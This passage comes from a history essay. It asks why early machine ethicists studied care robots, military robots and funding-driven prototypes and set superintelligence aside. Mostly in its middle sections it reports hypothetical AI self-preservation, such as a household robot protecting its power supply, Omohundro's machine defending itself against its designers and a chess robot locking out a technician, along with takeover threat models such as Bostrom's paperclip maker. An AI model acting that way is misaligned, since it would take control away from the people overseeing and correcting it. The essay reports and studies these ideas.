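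They proposed deferring the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and working on getting machines to act as if they were. The Andersons similarly argued that a machine can do the right thing, and justify it by an acceptable principle, without being responsible for it. They also doubted that a machine needed emotions, since it might learn to take suffering into account without feeling any, and emotions often stop people from doing what is right.

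These replies allowed the engineering to go ahead, but the debate on agency still took up attention, and it has little to do with the danger Bostrom described. If his paperclip maker turned a city into a factory, the inhabitants would be harmed whether or not the machine deserved blame. Questions about responsibility are more useful for a care robot, because after an accident someone has to compensate the patient, and the manufacturer, the nursing home and the programmer may each be liable.

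### What roboticists had to solve

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, explicitly set the larger question aside. In *On the Ethical Quandaries of a Practicing Roboticist*, he mentioned predictions that self-replicating robots would end human dominance of the world, citing Joy and Moravec. He wrote that he could take a stand on these "more alarmist perspectives" but would address "the here-and-now practice of robotics", and he chose three problems from his own career.

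Arkin worked on robots that can kill. He believed that the technology he had helped create would go to war with or without him, so he was studying how to give such robots an "artificial conscience" that would keep them within the laws of war. He had come to think that they could eventually behave better in battle than human soldiers.

Another was his work for Sony, which he had advised for nearly ten years on the robot dog AIBO and the humanoid QRIO. The aim was to make owners forget that the robot was not alive and form a lasting bond with it. Critics objected that this interferes with old people's right to remain in touch with the real world.

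Unemployment troubled him most. Robots are supposed to take over dull, dangerous and dirty jobs, such as those in shipyards, but a roboticist has no direct influence over what happens to the workers.

Arkin could act on each of these problems right away, by turning down a project, changing a design or raising the matter with his students. He had no superintelligence to redesign. This is a good reason for one roboticist to choose the problems he did, but it doesn't show that the whole profession should choose the same ones. In an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, he recalled that he began to feel responsible as he saw robotics starting to change the world. He took up the subject partly because he was invited to the first international workshop on robot ethics, held at Alfred Nobel's last home in San Remo.

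The roboticist George Bekey worried about malfunctions. In *Robots and Ethics* (2010), an interview in the same Austrian collection as Allen's, he complained that engineers ignore the ethical consequences of what they build until someone gets hurt. Factories put fences around industrial robots only after one malfunctioned in Japan and killed a worker. Bekey expected household robots to be fixed the same way, with "after-the-fact patches" to hardware and software, as far as cost, the law and competition allowed.

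Bekey did look further ahead, to a time 20 to 40 years away when robots might approach human intelligence. He thought Kurzweil had exaggerated in predicting that robots would demand equal rights by 2019, but he warned that nobody would be able to predict everything robots might do wrong. He asked whether a robot might mistake a parent's punishment of a child for an assault and injure the parent, and what a household robot would do to protect its power supply, and hence its existence, if the electricity failed.

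The last question is close to Omohundro's, but Bekey treated it as one of many possible conflicts that designers would deal with as they appeared. Omohundro thought a sufficiently capable machine would protect itself against the designers too. Learning from accidents has made factories much safer, but it works only if people survive the accident and can still change the machine.

Philosophers and roboticists shared an interest in the ethics of particular kinds of robots. In a report on autonomous military robots, Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) took up the distinction between operational and functional morality, discussed top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs, and then considered the laws of war. In *Robot Ethics*, Lin (2011) previewed a broader survey by the same three men, which divided the issues into safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. These categories did not rule out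 superintelligence, since a machine that escapes human control would fit easily under safety and errors, but they suited robots that people were already buying and operating, and that had already harmed people.

Public acceptance was a practical obstacle for such robots. Allen and colleagues noted that London Underground first tested driverless trains in April 1964. Four decades later, computers were driving Central line trains through stations, but a human driver still sat in the cab. Engineers said the automatic systems were safer than people, but passengers were not convinced. Allen and colleagues argued that machines able to make moral decisions would be allowed into places where they would otherwise seem too risky. When critics asked who would deploy an ethical machine given the possible liability, the Andersons similarly replied that the liability already existed and that machine ethics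 was a way to reduce it. These arguments were useful to a railway or a hospital, but they gave no reason to study the goals of a machine that no one was about to deploy.

### The view that AI is just another artifact

Most of these roboticists and philosophers set superintelligence aside. In *Just an Artifact*, Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, and Philip Kime argued that the fear of it was a mistake. They held that AI systems are artifacts that people design, commission and operate, and that their real dangers are misuse and carelessness, as with factories, advertising and weapons. They thought it was equally mistaken to hope that AI would preserve human culture after humanity was gone.

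Bryson and Kime attributed both errors to *over-identification*. People feel obligations toward things in which they recognize something of themselves. Other animals used to be the things most like humans, so people came to define themselves by what animals lack, chiefly language and reason. A machine that shows some of either therefore seems human, and people assume it has the rest of human nature too, including a desire for power. Their counterexample was Deep Blue, which could beat nearly anyone at chess although its program did not represent power, except perhaps in the values it gave the pieces.

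They proposed taking the same precautions with AI as with other technology. Credit card companies, for instance, used machine learning to spot purchases that didn't fit a customer's habits, but a human officer then phoned the customer to check. Such a system once blocked Allen's card when he tried to pay for fuel after driving from Texas to California. He hadn't used the card on the way, and it didn't work until he phoned the company and explained.

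This is a plausible account of why many people feared robots, and it fits the worry about selfish machines that the Andersons had tried to answer. But it does not show that the fear was unfounded, because people can believe something true for a bad reason. The main arguments for the fear also did not depend on machines resembling humans. Bostrom had warned in 2003 that anthropomorphizing superintelligence was "a most fecund source of misconceptions", and his hypothetical paperclip maker, like Deep Blue, has no desire for power.

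Bryson and Kime observed that internet worms compete for processing time and can disable computers around the world, even if neither the program nor its author intends this. They concluded that a worm has no ambition, but their example also shows, as Omohundro argued, that a program can seize resources and do widespread damage without any ambition.

Bryson and Kime could reply that a person released the worm and other people cleaned it up. They expected society to absorb AI gradually, as it had earlier inventions, and concluded, "There is no Singularity." Here they relied on the step-by-step argument, which assumes that people will be able to correct each machine before the next one arrives.

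### Two philosophers who took up superintelligence

Bostrom and David Chalmers were trained in philosophy and still worked on superintelligence. They differed from the machine ethicists mainly in the problems they brought to the subject and the readers they wrote for.

Bostrom began his paper for the Baden-Baden proceedings by calling the ethics of superintelligence "quite distinct" from any ethical problem in current automation. A colleague working on current automation could take this as permission to continue without addressing superintelligence. The paper's ten references include books on nanotechnology, an online discussion of Vinge's ideas and two works by Yudkowsky, but no standard work of moral philosophy. The Andersons, by contrast, built on Ross, Rawls and medical ethics textbooks.

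Bostrom held a post in Oxford's philosophy faculty, but he often wrote for people who studied the future. In 1998 he published an article in a futures journal on how long superintelligence would take. His *When machines outsmart humans* appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2003, and the journal also printed five commentaries and his reply to them, *Taking intelligent machines seriously*. Wallach led a seminar for interns at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and Susan Leigh Anderson specialized in applied ethics, so the ethics of robots that care for patients was close to work they both already did.

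Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, set out the case for an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). He described three steps: AI as intelligent as people, then AI more intelligent than any person, and then AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He expected all this within centuries unless something such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop prevented it. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Many machine ethicists could have agreed with those dates, so a belief that superintelligence was decades away can't by itself explain why they set it aside.

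Chalmers had been thinking about the subject since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, but wrote his article only after the organizers of the 2009 Singularity Summit invited him to speak. The article, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, discussed the intelligence explosion and whether a person who uploaded his brain to a computer would still be conscious and the same person. Chalmers used the singularity much as the Andersons used care robots, as a source of hard cases for problems in his own specialty.

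The journal published 26 responses. Dennett thought that people's dependence on the internet was a more important topic, and the computer scientist Drew McDermott said the same of environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. In a reply also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if another is more important. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. By that standard, no individual machine ethicist was wrong to choose care robots, but the field could have spared a few people to study superintelligence.

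Selmer Bringsjord, who had wanted robots to prove that their actions were permissible, rejected Chalmers's argument. He held that human minds can do things no ordinary computer can, however fast it runs, and that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful class. If he is right, AI will never reach the human level, and an intelligence explosion can't start.

Chalmers replied that intelligence is not the same as computational class. If human minds are ordinary computers, then a mouse, an average person and Einstein all belong to the same class, and there may be plenty of room for intelligence greater than Einstein's. If human minds exceed ordinary computers, they presumably do so by some natural process that engineers might also learn to use.

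## How research money favored limited applications

Chalmers wanted at least a hundred people to think hard about the singularity, which would have required funding. In the 2000s, US government agencies funded some of the best-known work in machine ethics. This work produced prototypes, surveys and reports about machines that engineers could build within a few years. The agencies may have steered researchers toward such machines, or the researchers who applied for and won grants may already have preferred them. The dates and terms of the grants help distinguish these explanations.

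### The Andersons' exploratory grants

In November 2004 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, awarded Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen $110,631 for work from January 2005 to December 2006. In the abstract of award 0500133, *SGER: Towards Machine Ethics*, they promised two prototypes "in limited domains". One would use an ethical dimension to its own advantage. The other would learn how to weigh competing duties, and so give an ethical theory the decision procedure it lacked. They also promised a website, a paper explaining the aims of machine ethics and answering objections to it, and a AAAI symposium, tentatively in fall 2005.

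SGER stands for Small Grants for Exploratory Research, a scheme that NSF ran from 1990 to 2006 for ideas that might not survive the usual review by outside experts. As Wagner and Alexander explained in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013), a researcher typically talked to an NSF program officer and then sent in a proposal of a few pages, and the officer decided without consulting outsiders. The original rules limited grants to two years and $200,000. In fiscal year 2005, NSF approved 76% of these proposals, more than three times the rate for proposals that went to reviewers.

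The average SGER grant was about $54,000, so the Andersons and Armen got roughly twice the usual amount. Split equally, the grant still came to only about $18,400 a year each, and their universities would normally have kept part of that for overheads. The rest might pay for some free time, equipment and travel, but it was unlikely to persuade anyone to change careers.

NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER) program invited proposals for "exploratory and high-risk research", meaning research that might come to nothing. A study of what goals to give a self-improving machine would have fitted that description if a program officer thought it belonged to a field that NSF normally supported.

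In practice, program officers may have been more cautious. They could commit up to 5% of the agency's funds to such grants, but a review in 2001 found that they were using about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander also found that more than 10% of the projects had led to transformative results. They considered this suspiciously high for a high-risk scheme and concluded that officers had kept to fairly safe bets. (Officers with good judgment would have produced the same figure.)

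The promise of a working prototype narrowed the subject more than NSF's rules did. In two years, three people can write a program that ranks a doctor's two options, but they can't build even a small superintelligence to experiment on. Still, the Andersons and Armen also promised a position paper, so NSF was willing to pay for argument as well as software. They could have given superintelligence a few pages of that paper with little extra work. They even warned in their abstract that relying on machine intelligence "without some restraint can be dangerous". Yudkowsky could have written the same warning, but they were thinking of machines that work with less supervision than a car assembly robot.

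The Andersons were already writing small programs before their NSF grant began in January 2005, so the grant did not turn them toward such work. They date JEREMY, their utilitarian calculator, to a 2004 AAAI workshop.

NSF later gave Michael Anderson two more exploratory grants. One of them, award 1151305 (*EAGER: A General Ethical Dilemma Analyzer*), was worth $76,243 and ran from September 2011 to May 2015. EAGER was one of two schemes that replaced SGER. According to the grant database Grantome, Anderson proposed a general method for discovering ethical principles, which he would apply wherever machines deal closely with people and then submit to independent evaluation. The project produced GenEth, the program that generated the flawed principle about when a car should take control from its driver.

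According to Grantome, he chose the care of old people as a "test bed" for award 1449155. He planned to list the ethically significant actions of a care robot, find a principle that ranks them, and check that principle with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares a machine's choices with an ethicist's. The principle would then control a simulated robot in a simulated assisted-living facility, and later a real robot in a laboratory. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reported on both a simulated and a real robot, much as he had planned.

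The same program officer, Ephraim Glinert, handled all three awards, which suggests that they reflected one official's lasting interest in machine ethics more than a government plan for it.

In all three abstracts, the applicants argued that the public would more readily accept machines that behaved ethically. For the second award, Anderson promised to "bolster society's support" for autonomous systems. NSF expects every applicant to describe a project's wider benefits, and public acceptance of robots is an easy benefit to describe. A researcher who suspected that very capable machines would be uncontrollable could not have promised to increase public acceptance of them, though preventing a catastrophe would also count as a benefit.

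### Who paid for the work on care robots

Care robots were easy to justify in public. Pollack (2005) argued in *Intelligent Technology for an Aging Population* that technology that lets old people stay at home longer improves their lives and could save enormous amounts of money. In their announcement, the organizers of a 2005 symposium on AI in eldercare wrote of a "looming demographic crisis", with more old people and fewer people to look after them. NSF's *The Implications of Making Care-giving Robots Lifelike* gives reminding an old person to take her medication as an example of a useful task, and the Andersons had their robot do the same task.

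The Andersons had a good opportunity to learn what funders of care technology wanted. The eldercare symposium took place in the same hotel, on the same November weekend, as the machine ethics symposium they chaired with Armen. They presented MedEthEx, their program that gives advice about patients who refuse treatment, in a session that the two meetings shared. They had 45 minutes, while most papers at the eldercare meeting got 25. Susan Leigh Anderson also moderated a panel there on the ethics of care technology, and an official from the National Institute on Aging, a government body that funds research on old age, gave a keynote talk. The day before, AAAI had held a seminar on funding for AI, open to all registrants.

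Their own grants, however, came from the part of NSF that pays for computing research. The abstract for the first grant did not mention medicine or old people, although MedEthEx fits its promise of a prototype that learns to weigh duties. The second grant was for a general method. Anderson made care central only in the third, and even then he used it to test a method he also had in mind for driverless cars and search and rescue. Each project used care as its example, but the NSF program that funded it had a different purpose.

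The robot Nao, which the Andersons described in *Robot Be Good* in 2010, is a clearer example. The first NSF award ended in December 2006 and the second began in September 2011. In the more than four and a half years between them, the Andersons devised the imaginary care robot EthEl and put an ethical principle into Nao. *EthEl*, a page about the project by the software company Franz, presents Nao as the first robot with such a principle, and UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* also publicized it.

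Another source may have paid for some of this work. The Andersons may also have kept going hoping for a further grant, and Michael Anderson eventually got two. But if they had taken up care only because an agency was paying for it, they would have had good reason to stop at this point.

Other machine ethicists also found an audience among care researchers. AAAI held another eldercare symposium in November 2008, with a panel on machine ethics. The audience watched a video of a simple mobile robot that raised ethical problems, according to *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium* (2008), a post on Wallach and Allen's blog, Moral Machines. Listeners with a practical problem can influence an ethicist's choice of topic even if they provide no funding.

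In the European Union, a care program paid for work on ethics. The European Commission funded ACCOMPANY, a project on robot companions for old people, under an objective for "Ageing & Wellbeing". *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms* (Draper and Sorell, 2012) was one of the project's reports. The funder had chosen the topic before the report was written, and a chapter on superintelligence would have been off the subject. But the project came too late to explain anything in the 2000s, and the report was about norms for people who develop and use robots, which is not quite machine ethics.

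### What the Army and Navy paid for

The Army Research Office funded Ronald Arkin's work on armed robots from the beginning. It gave him a three-year contract in 2006, and he submitted his final report in September 2009. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin 2009) lists two tasks: finding out what people thought about robots that kill, and building an ethical code into a robot's control system so that the robot would obey the laws of war and its rules of engagement.

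Arkin and his student Lilia Moshkina completed the opinion survey in October 2007. They questioned soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public online. Of the respondents, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought a robot should be able to refuse an order it found unethical. Only 11% of the respondents were women, and the typical respondent was a young, well-educated man who liked technology, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion.

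For the second task, Arkin and his students wrote three pieces of software:

- The *ethical governor* sits between the robot's planning system and its controls, and checks any lethal action before the robot carries it out. They tested it on a simulated unmanned aircraft.
- The *responsibility advisor* tells the people who deploy the robot what they will be responsible for.
- The *ethical adaptor* uses a model of guilt to change the robot's behavior after it has done something wrong.

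Like Bringsjord's proofs, these tests do not show what a cleverer planning system could achieve through permitted actions. Omohundro would have considered that the important question, but Arkin could complete both of his tasks without answering it.

While working under the Army contract, Arkin still had contact with people who were asking about superintelligence. In March 2008 he presented one of his Army-supported papers at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis, where Omohundro replied to his remark about chess machines. Arkin was by then in the second year of the project, and even if Omohundro had persuaded him completely, he would still have had to deliver an ethical governor to the Army.

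It is hard to say whether the Army chose Arkin's topic. He had his own reasons for wanting armed robots to obey the law, and the Army wanted to know how far it could trust such machines. In 2007 it invited proposals for unmanned systems and asked bidders to consider letting the systems attack without human intervention. Routledge's description of Arkin's book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, also cites his work with the Office of Naval Research, DARPA and defense companies. Over a long career, a researcher and his sponsors can come to share interests, so that neither has to persuade the other.

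The Office of Naval Research funded the ethics report *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, December 2008) through two awards, whose numbers date them to 2007 and 2008. Lin, Bekey and Abney told the Navy that nobody needed to build an ethically infallible robot. Their goal was "more practical and immediate", a machine that commits fewer war crimes than human soldiers do. They had reason to hurry, because Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. According to news reports they cited, American forces had already sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan.

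The Navy's money let Lin and colleagues look beyond the next few years. They promised to discuss issues "both near- and far-term" and included a section on future scenarios. They were surprised that the Defense Department's plan for unmanned systems from 2007 to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics". Military planners were looking 25 years ahead but had left out even the ethics of robots already in the field. Lin and colleagues had to argue that ethics deserved attention at all, and warned that ignoring it could provoke a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food.

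By 2014 the Navy had become willing to fund machine ethics. Tucker (2014), in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, reported that the Office of Naval Research would give $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Rensselaer, Brown, Yale and Georgetown. That is $1.5 million a year, about 27 times the annual value of the Andersons' first NSF grant. Paul Bello, who directed the office's cognitive science program, said that self-driving cars were already legal in several states and that researchers on their ethics were "playing catch-up". He did not want the same to happen in a military setting, where lives were at stake. The Defense Department prohibited fully autonomous lethal robots, but Bello thought that unarmed ones would also face moral decisions, such as whom to treat first after a disaster.

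In Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, the researchers promised to study how people make moral judgments and to build a robot that reasons in several stages. The fastest stage would only flag a situation as ethically charged. Slower stages would use analogy and then formal logic, and the robot would justify its decision to people in English. The project would end with demonstrations of robots acting ethically while conditions changed and goals conflicted.

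For awards of this kind, the Defense Department publishes a list of topics and teams of universities compete, so the funder chooses the subject. But in this case the funder had a machine ethicist on its staff, Bello, who had worked with Selmer Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas on the 2006 paper about robots that prove their actions are permissible. Bringsjord was on the team that received the money. By 2014, then, machine ethicists had partly shaped the Navy's view of which problems were worth funding.

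Omohundro praised the grant for this near-term project. He told Tucker that the military was rapidly creating systems that would have to make moral decisions, and that it was critical to make those decisions carefully. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who was less worried about superintelligence than Omohundro, criticized the project. He thought that a robot with built-in rules of ethics "won't really care", and feared that the military might extend a system for helping wounded soldiers to weapons that decide whom to kill.

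The project's researchers later looked beyond its original examples. Their publication list includes a 2017 paper on "value alignment", a newer name for the problem of giving machines goals that suit people. The grant dates from 2014, so it can't explain why machine ethicists neglected that problem in the 2000s, but it shows that researchers funded to work on near-term robots can still write about it.

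### Testing the funding explanation

The Andersons took up machine ethics before money became available and stayed interested after it ran out, which suggests that funders did not choose the topic for them. The gap in Ross's theory had given Susan Leigh Anderson her own reason to enter the field. Allen, Varner and Zinser published their article on artificial moral agents in 2000, before any of the grants described here. Funders more plausibly chose Arkin's topic, because his tasks closely matched his sponsor's needs.

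Funders can also change what a field studies without persuading any researcher to switch topics. Suppose that ten researchers work on near-term machines and two work on superintelligence, and that funders support five of the ten and neither of the two. Each grant pays to train three students, who go on to work on near-term machines. The field then has 25 people working on near-term machines and still two on superintelligence, whose share has fallen from one in six to about one in fourteen.

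The numbers are invented, but three students per grant is reasonable. Arkin's Army contract paid for half the time of three graduate students, part of an undergraduate's time, and a tenth of his own. It supported six conference papers and 26 talks, including one at the Yale center where Wallach led a seminar. Machine ethics was so small that a few contracts like this could noticeably change what newcomers read and whom they met. The effect would have grown over the decade, so it better explains why the field kept its near-term focus than why it began with one.

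Philosophers depend less on research money than roboticists do. Arkin needed students, software and test scenarios, whereas a philosopher with a teaching post can write about superintelligence without funding. Hibbard did something similar in the paper he submitted to the 2005 symposium. He worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, where he was unlikely to win a grant for the ethics of superintelligent machines, and he proposed a political movement, which did not require a laboratory. If lack of money had been the main obstacle, one would expect many philosophers to have written about superintelligence.

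Few researchers who were free to choose topics without practical applications wrote about superintelligence, and some used that freedom to write about other remote subjects. In *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, Torrance (2005) asked whether the Universal Declaration of Human Rights should one day cover humanoid robots. He described a view that a robot could have inherent rights only if it were a sentient organism and not a mere machine. An agency that wanted a working prototype would have had little use for this, so Torrance was not choosing his topic for its practical applications. Yet he wrote then about the rights of future robots, not the goals of very powerful ones.

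The Singularity Institute, by contrast, relied on private donations, so Yudkowsky could work there on Friendly AI without a university post or a promise to deliver a robot. The few people willing to pay for research on superintelligence gave because they cared about the subject, but Yudkowsky had chosen it before most of them gave anything. As with the Andersons and NSF, the money went to somebody who already wanted to do the work, and nobody knows what the Andersons would have done with the same donors.

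Private funding affected who heard about the Singularity Institute's research. An academic grant usually leads to journal articles, conference talks and students who move to other universities. The Institute published much of its early work on its own website, where a philosopher who specialized in medical ethics was unlikely to come across it. If the NSF had funded even one university study of Friendly AI, more machine ethicists would probably have had to respond to it.

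The best evidence that funders kept superintelligence out would be a rejected proposal on the subject. NSF's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* counted 580 people who had applied for an SGER grant between 2002 and 2007 and had never received one. The agency planned to ask them why they thought it had turned them down, and the possible answers included "too risky" and "not risky enough". Even a complete set of replies would leave out anyone who gave up before applying. Applicants had to contact a program officer before submitting anything, so a researcher with an idea about superintelligence could have dropped it after one discouraging phone call.

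## The fear of being taken for science fiction

Colleagues can discourage a researcher from pursuing a subject as effectively as a program officer can, and their remarks leave even fewer records. Machine ethicists depended on their colleagues' goodwill because they wanted AI researchers to build ethics into real systems and philosophers to make their theories more precise for this purpose. But people in both professions suspected that robots with morals were science fiction.

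A new field can gain respect by avoiding ideas more fanciful than its own, even if some of its members think the arguments for those ideas are sound. Suppose a computer scientist hears a talk on machine ethics and, having no time to read the papers, judges the field by what the talk covers. If the speaker shows her a robot that lectures an old woman about her pills, she sees a flaw in a product. If he then discusses a machine that takes over the world, she may decide that the robot is just as fanciful. The speaker then loses standing, and so does everyone else in the field, including people who never mentioned such a machine.

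### Michael Anderson's recollection

Michael Anderson said that he and Susan Leigh Anderson "purposefully limited the scope" of their research to immediate, practical concerns. Around the turn of the century, he recalled, most people thought machine ethics was science fiction and would remain so for the foreseeable future. The Andersons hoped to convince at least some of these doubters that the need for it was real. His account appears in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a discussion with Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos, two researchers at the University of Athens.

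Anderson added that it remained to be seen whether superintelligence would also turn from fiction into fact. If it did, and people had given little thought to how they wanted such machines to treat them, they would probably have little say in how they were treated. This is close to Bostrom's view. Although Anderson had set the question aside, he evidently did not think it was silly.

He was speaking about sixteen years after the Andersons' first NSF grant began. By then, saying that the founders had left superintelligence out for strategic reasons made them look more farsighted than admitting that they had hardly considered it. Gounaris and Kosteletos had also just asked him whether an impartial superintelligence would care about ethics at all, so he may have been explaining why he had no better answer.

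Susan Leigh Anderson answered the same question without mentioning reputation. She objected to AI researchers' wish to reproduce human intelligence and values, because people are far from ideal. Elsewhere in the discussion, she said she expected autonomous machines to work in particular domains for the foreseeable future. That belief would have led her to the same research even without the risk of ridicule. Although Michael Anderson said "we," the two may therefore have had different reasons.

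### The charge in texts of the time

The Andersons were already complaining about the stigma in 2007. They wrote that the foremost challenge on the AI side might be to convince AI researchers that machines needed ethical principles. They reported that some critics called machine ethics the stuff of science fiction because machines were not sophisticated enough to require ethical restraint and might never be. This confirms Michael Anderson's recollection that people dismissed the field as fiction, but not his recollection that their dismissal decided what the Andersons studied.

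The Andersons' reply to their critics suggests how the fear of being taken for science fiction could have led machine ethicists to set aside superintelligence. To critics who said their subject didn't exist, they replied that machines with enough autonomy already did. That answer works only if you can point to such a machine, and it is stronger when the machine is a humble one. In their 2011 anthology, the Andersons pointed to the pillbox robot. They also quoted Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, which had warned that companies were developing smart homes largely without ethical research. A skeptical computer scientist would find it hard to dismiss the Academy as dreamers. If the Andersons had used a superintelligence as their example, they would have conceded the critics' point, because none existed.

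In their 2006 article *Why Machine Ethics*, Allen and colleagues asked whether they were crossing the line into science fiction or, worse, into the "science fantasy" often associated with AI. They thought this might be a fair charge if they were predicting that walking, talking machines would replace the people others turn to for moral guidance. "But we're not futurists," they wrote, and they did not know whether the apparent barriers to AI were real or illusory. They were interested in small steps from existing technology that might or might not lead to full AI.

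This frank admission of uncertainty does not fit with what Allen and colleagues had stated flatly two pages earlier, that advanced robots would not "enslave or exterminate us". People who do not know whether AI is possible cannot say what an advanced AI would do. They supported the prediction only by saying that humans have always adapted to their technology and that the benefits of autonomous machines would most likely outweigh the drawbacks. They did add that nobody could just sit back and hope for the best.

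Allen and colleagues also called it a safe bet that the disasters in the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films would not happen before 2029 and 2199, the dates they gave for them. The joke is fair to the films, but they had more serious versions of the idea available. They cited books by Kurzweil and Moravec in the same article, and Smit had edited the proceedings that contained Bostrom's paper about the paperclip maker. They were writing a short article for engineers, who probably knew the films better than they knew Bostrom. Still, an author who rebuts only the silliest version of an idea is usually telling readers that he sides with its critics.

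The accounts from the two groups of founders are not independent. Allen and colleagues thanked the Andersons for their help and encouragement with the article, so they had probably discussed how to defend the field. Their texts are better evidence that the founders felt they had to answer the charge than of how many people made it.

### Moral machines as a joke

The charge persisted in 2011, when Allen wrote that many of his colleagues considered the idea of moral machines "a kind of joke". They insisted that machines do only what people tell them to do, so a robot that robbed a bar would need someone to instruct it or build it for that purpose. In their view, morality is an issue only for creatures that can choose to do wrong. This objection had little to do with how soon such machines might arrive.

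Modest examples are a poor reply to this objection. A pillbox robot does only what its designers told it to do, so a philosopher can blame them when it behaves badly. Omohundro's chess robot would have been a better reply, because nobody told it to lock out the technician. Machine ethicists avoided discussing very capable machines, and so gave up the clearest example of a machine following its instructions and still doing something terrible that nobody asked for.

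Allen showed he was sensitive about the charge when he and Dancy discussed whether anyone should be trying to build such machines. Allen wrote that if people really had no clue how to do it, urging them to try would just express a "science fiction hope", which he had been "at pains to avoid". Dancy, who had not mentioned science fiction, replied that Allen had misread him slightly, since he had meant only machines that follow principles, not machines with subtle judgment.

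Dancy was the more adventurous of the two. He suggested that neural networks might learn from earlier cases much as children do, and that people might then copy what one machine had learned directly into another. Since each person has to learn individually, copying one machine's learning into a million others is one way machines might quickly overtake people. But Dancy had made his name in moral philosophy and wrote about machine ethics only as an outsider, so he could speculate about machines without embarrassing his own field.

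Other readers with opposing views criticized Allen. One, who had run an engineering department for over thirty years, called much of the discussion naive because corporate lawyers and public relations consultants would make all the decisions. Another complained that skepticism alone did not refute Kurzweil's singularity. If Allen had said more in favor of superintelligence, he might have pleased the second reader, but he would have confirmed the first reader's view that philosophers were naive.

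### Where the stigma came from

AI researchers had once made bold claims without embarrassment. According to Nilsson (2010), a Stanford computer scientist who worked in AI for decades before writing a history of it, many of the field's founders aimed for human-level intelligence. In 1957 Herbert Simon said machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. A few years later, Marvin Minsky wrote that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence the coming era and quite possibly dominate it.

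AI progressed more slowly than its researchers had expected, and the field lost funding. In 1973 the British scientist James Lighthill reported to the Science Research Council that no part of AI had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government then ended its support for AI research at most universities. In the 1980s investors rushed into expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem, but that boom collapsed too. According to Wikipedia's *AI effect*, many researchers in the early 1990s found that they could get more funding and sell more software if they avoided the name "artificial intelligence". Singularity Weblog's *AI is So Hot, We’ve Forgotten All About the AI Winter* quotes Nilsson as recalling that plenty of work went on at first in the earlier period, "but it stalled".

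The public was skeptical as well. In the 1980s, Nilsson wrote that many AI scientists expected machines to surpass human mental abilities within fifty years. A reader asked several friends who weren't "into computers" what they thought, and a typical response was, "They've been watching too much television."

Researchers learned to promise less. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described a major shift from programs meant to solve problems as generally as people do toward "performance programs", which are highly competent in one limited area. He thought AI was about to turn back toward general intelligence. MedEthEx, which the Andersons built a decade later, is a performance program in his sense because it handles one type of dilemma in one profession.

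Some of the pressure came from funders. When Nilsson proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors would ask, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" They were seldom satisfied to hear that it was general-purpose. Nilsson also complained that concern for respectability had had a "stultifying effect" on some AI researchers. He had heard them say that people used to criticize AI for being flashy and that, now that it had made solid progress, they should not risk their respectability. As a result, he thought, they concentrated on aids to human thought and neglected the attempt to mechanize human-level intelligence. Bostrom quoted this complaint in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and added that several other founders of AI, including Minsky and McCarthy, had voiced the same sentiment.

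Nilsson was reporting other people's motives and wanted them to change course, so he may have been unfair to them. Some researchers gave up the old goal for different reasons. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford argued that AI had no need to copy human minds, because airplanes fly without imitating birds and there was no shortage of human minds. But Nilsson had spent his career among the people he described and was repeating what they had told him, so he is a better witness than an outsider guessing at their motives.

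Nilsson returned to the subject in 2005 with *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, whose title sounds like the reply he had come to expect. He proposed measuring progress toward human-level AI by the share of people's paid jobs that machines could do acceptably. This "employment test" replaced a vague ambition with something people could count, and it didn't require a conscious robot. In 2006, *Skeptic* magazine published a gloomier assessment by Kassan, *A.I. Gone Awry: The Futile Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, the same year that Allen and colleagues denied being futurists.

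Machine ethicists thus wanted the approval of a profession whose members had learned not to make large claims. Many AI researchers avoided the subject of human-level AI, and a machine with morals sounded to them like human-level AI. Machine ethicists responded by staying away from superintelligence, which sounded even more far-fetched. Even Nilsson was careful, writing that the idea of a singularity had "provoked much derision", calling some of Kurzweil's predictions rather outlandish, and leaving readers to judge for themselves. But he then asked whether anyone could define what it would mean for superintelligent machines to serve only socially acceptable goals, and he described Omohundro's work on the danger. He was at the end of a long career and could ask such questions without much risk to himself.

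### Borrowing from fiction

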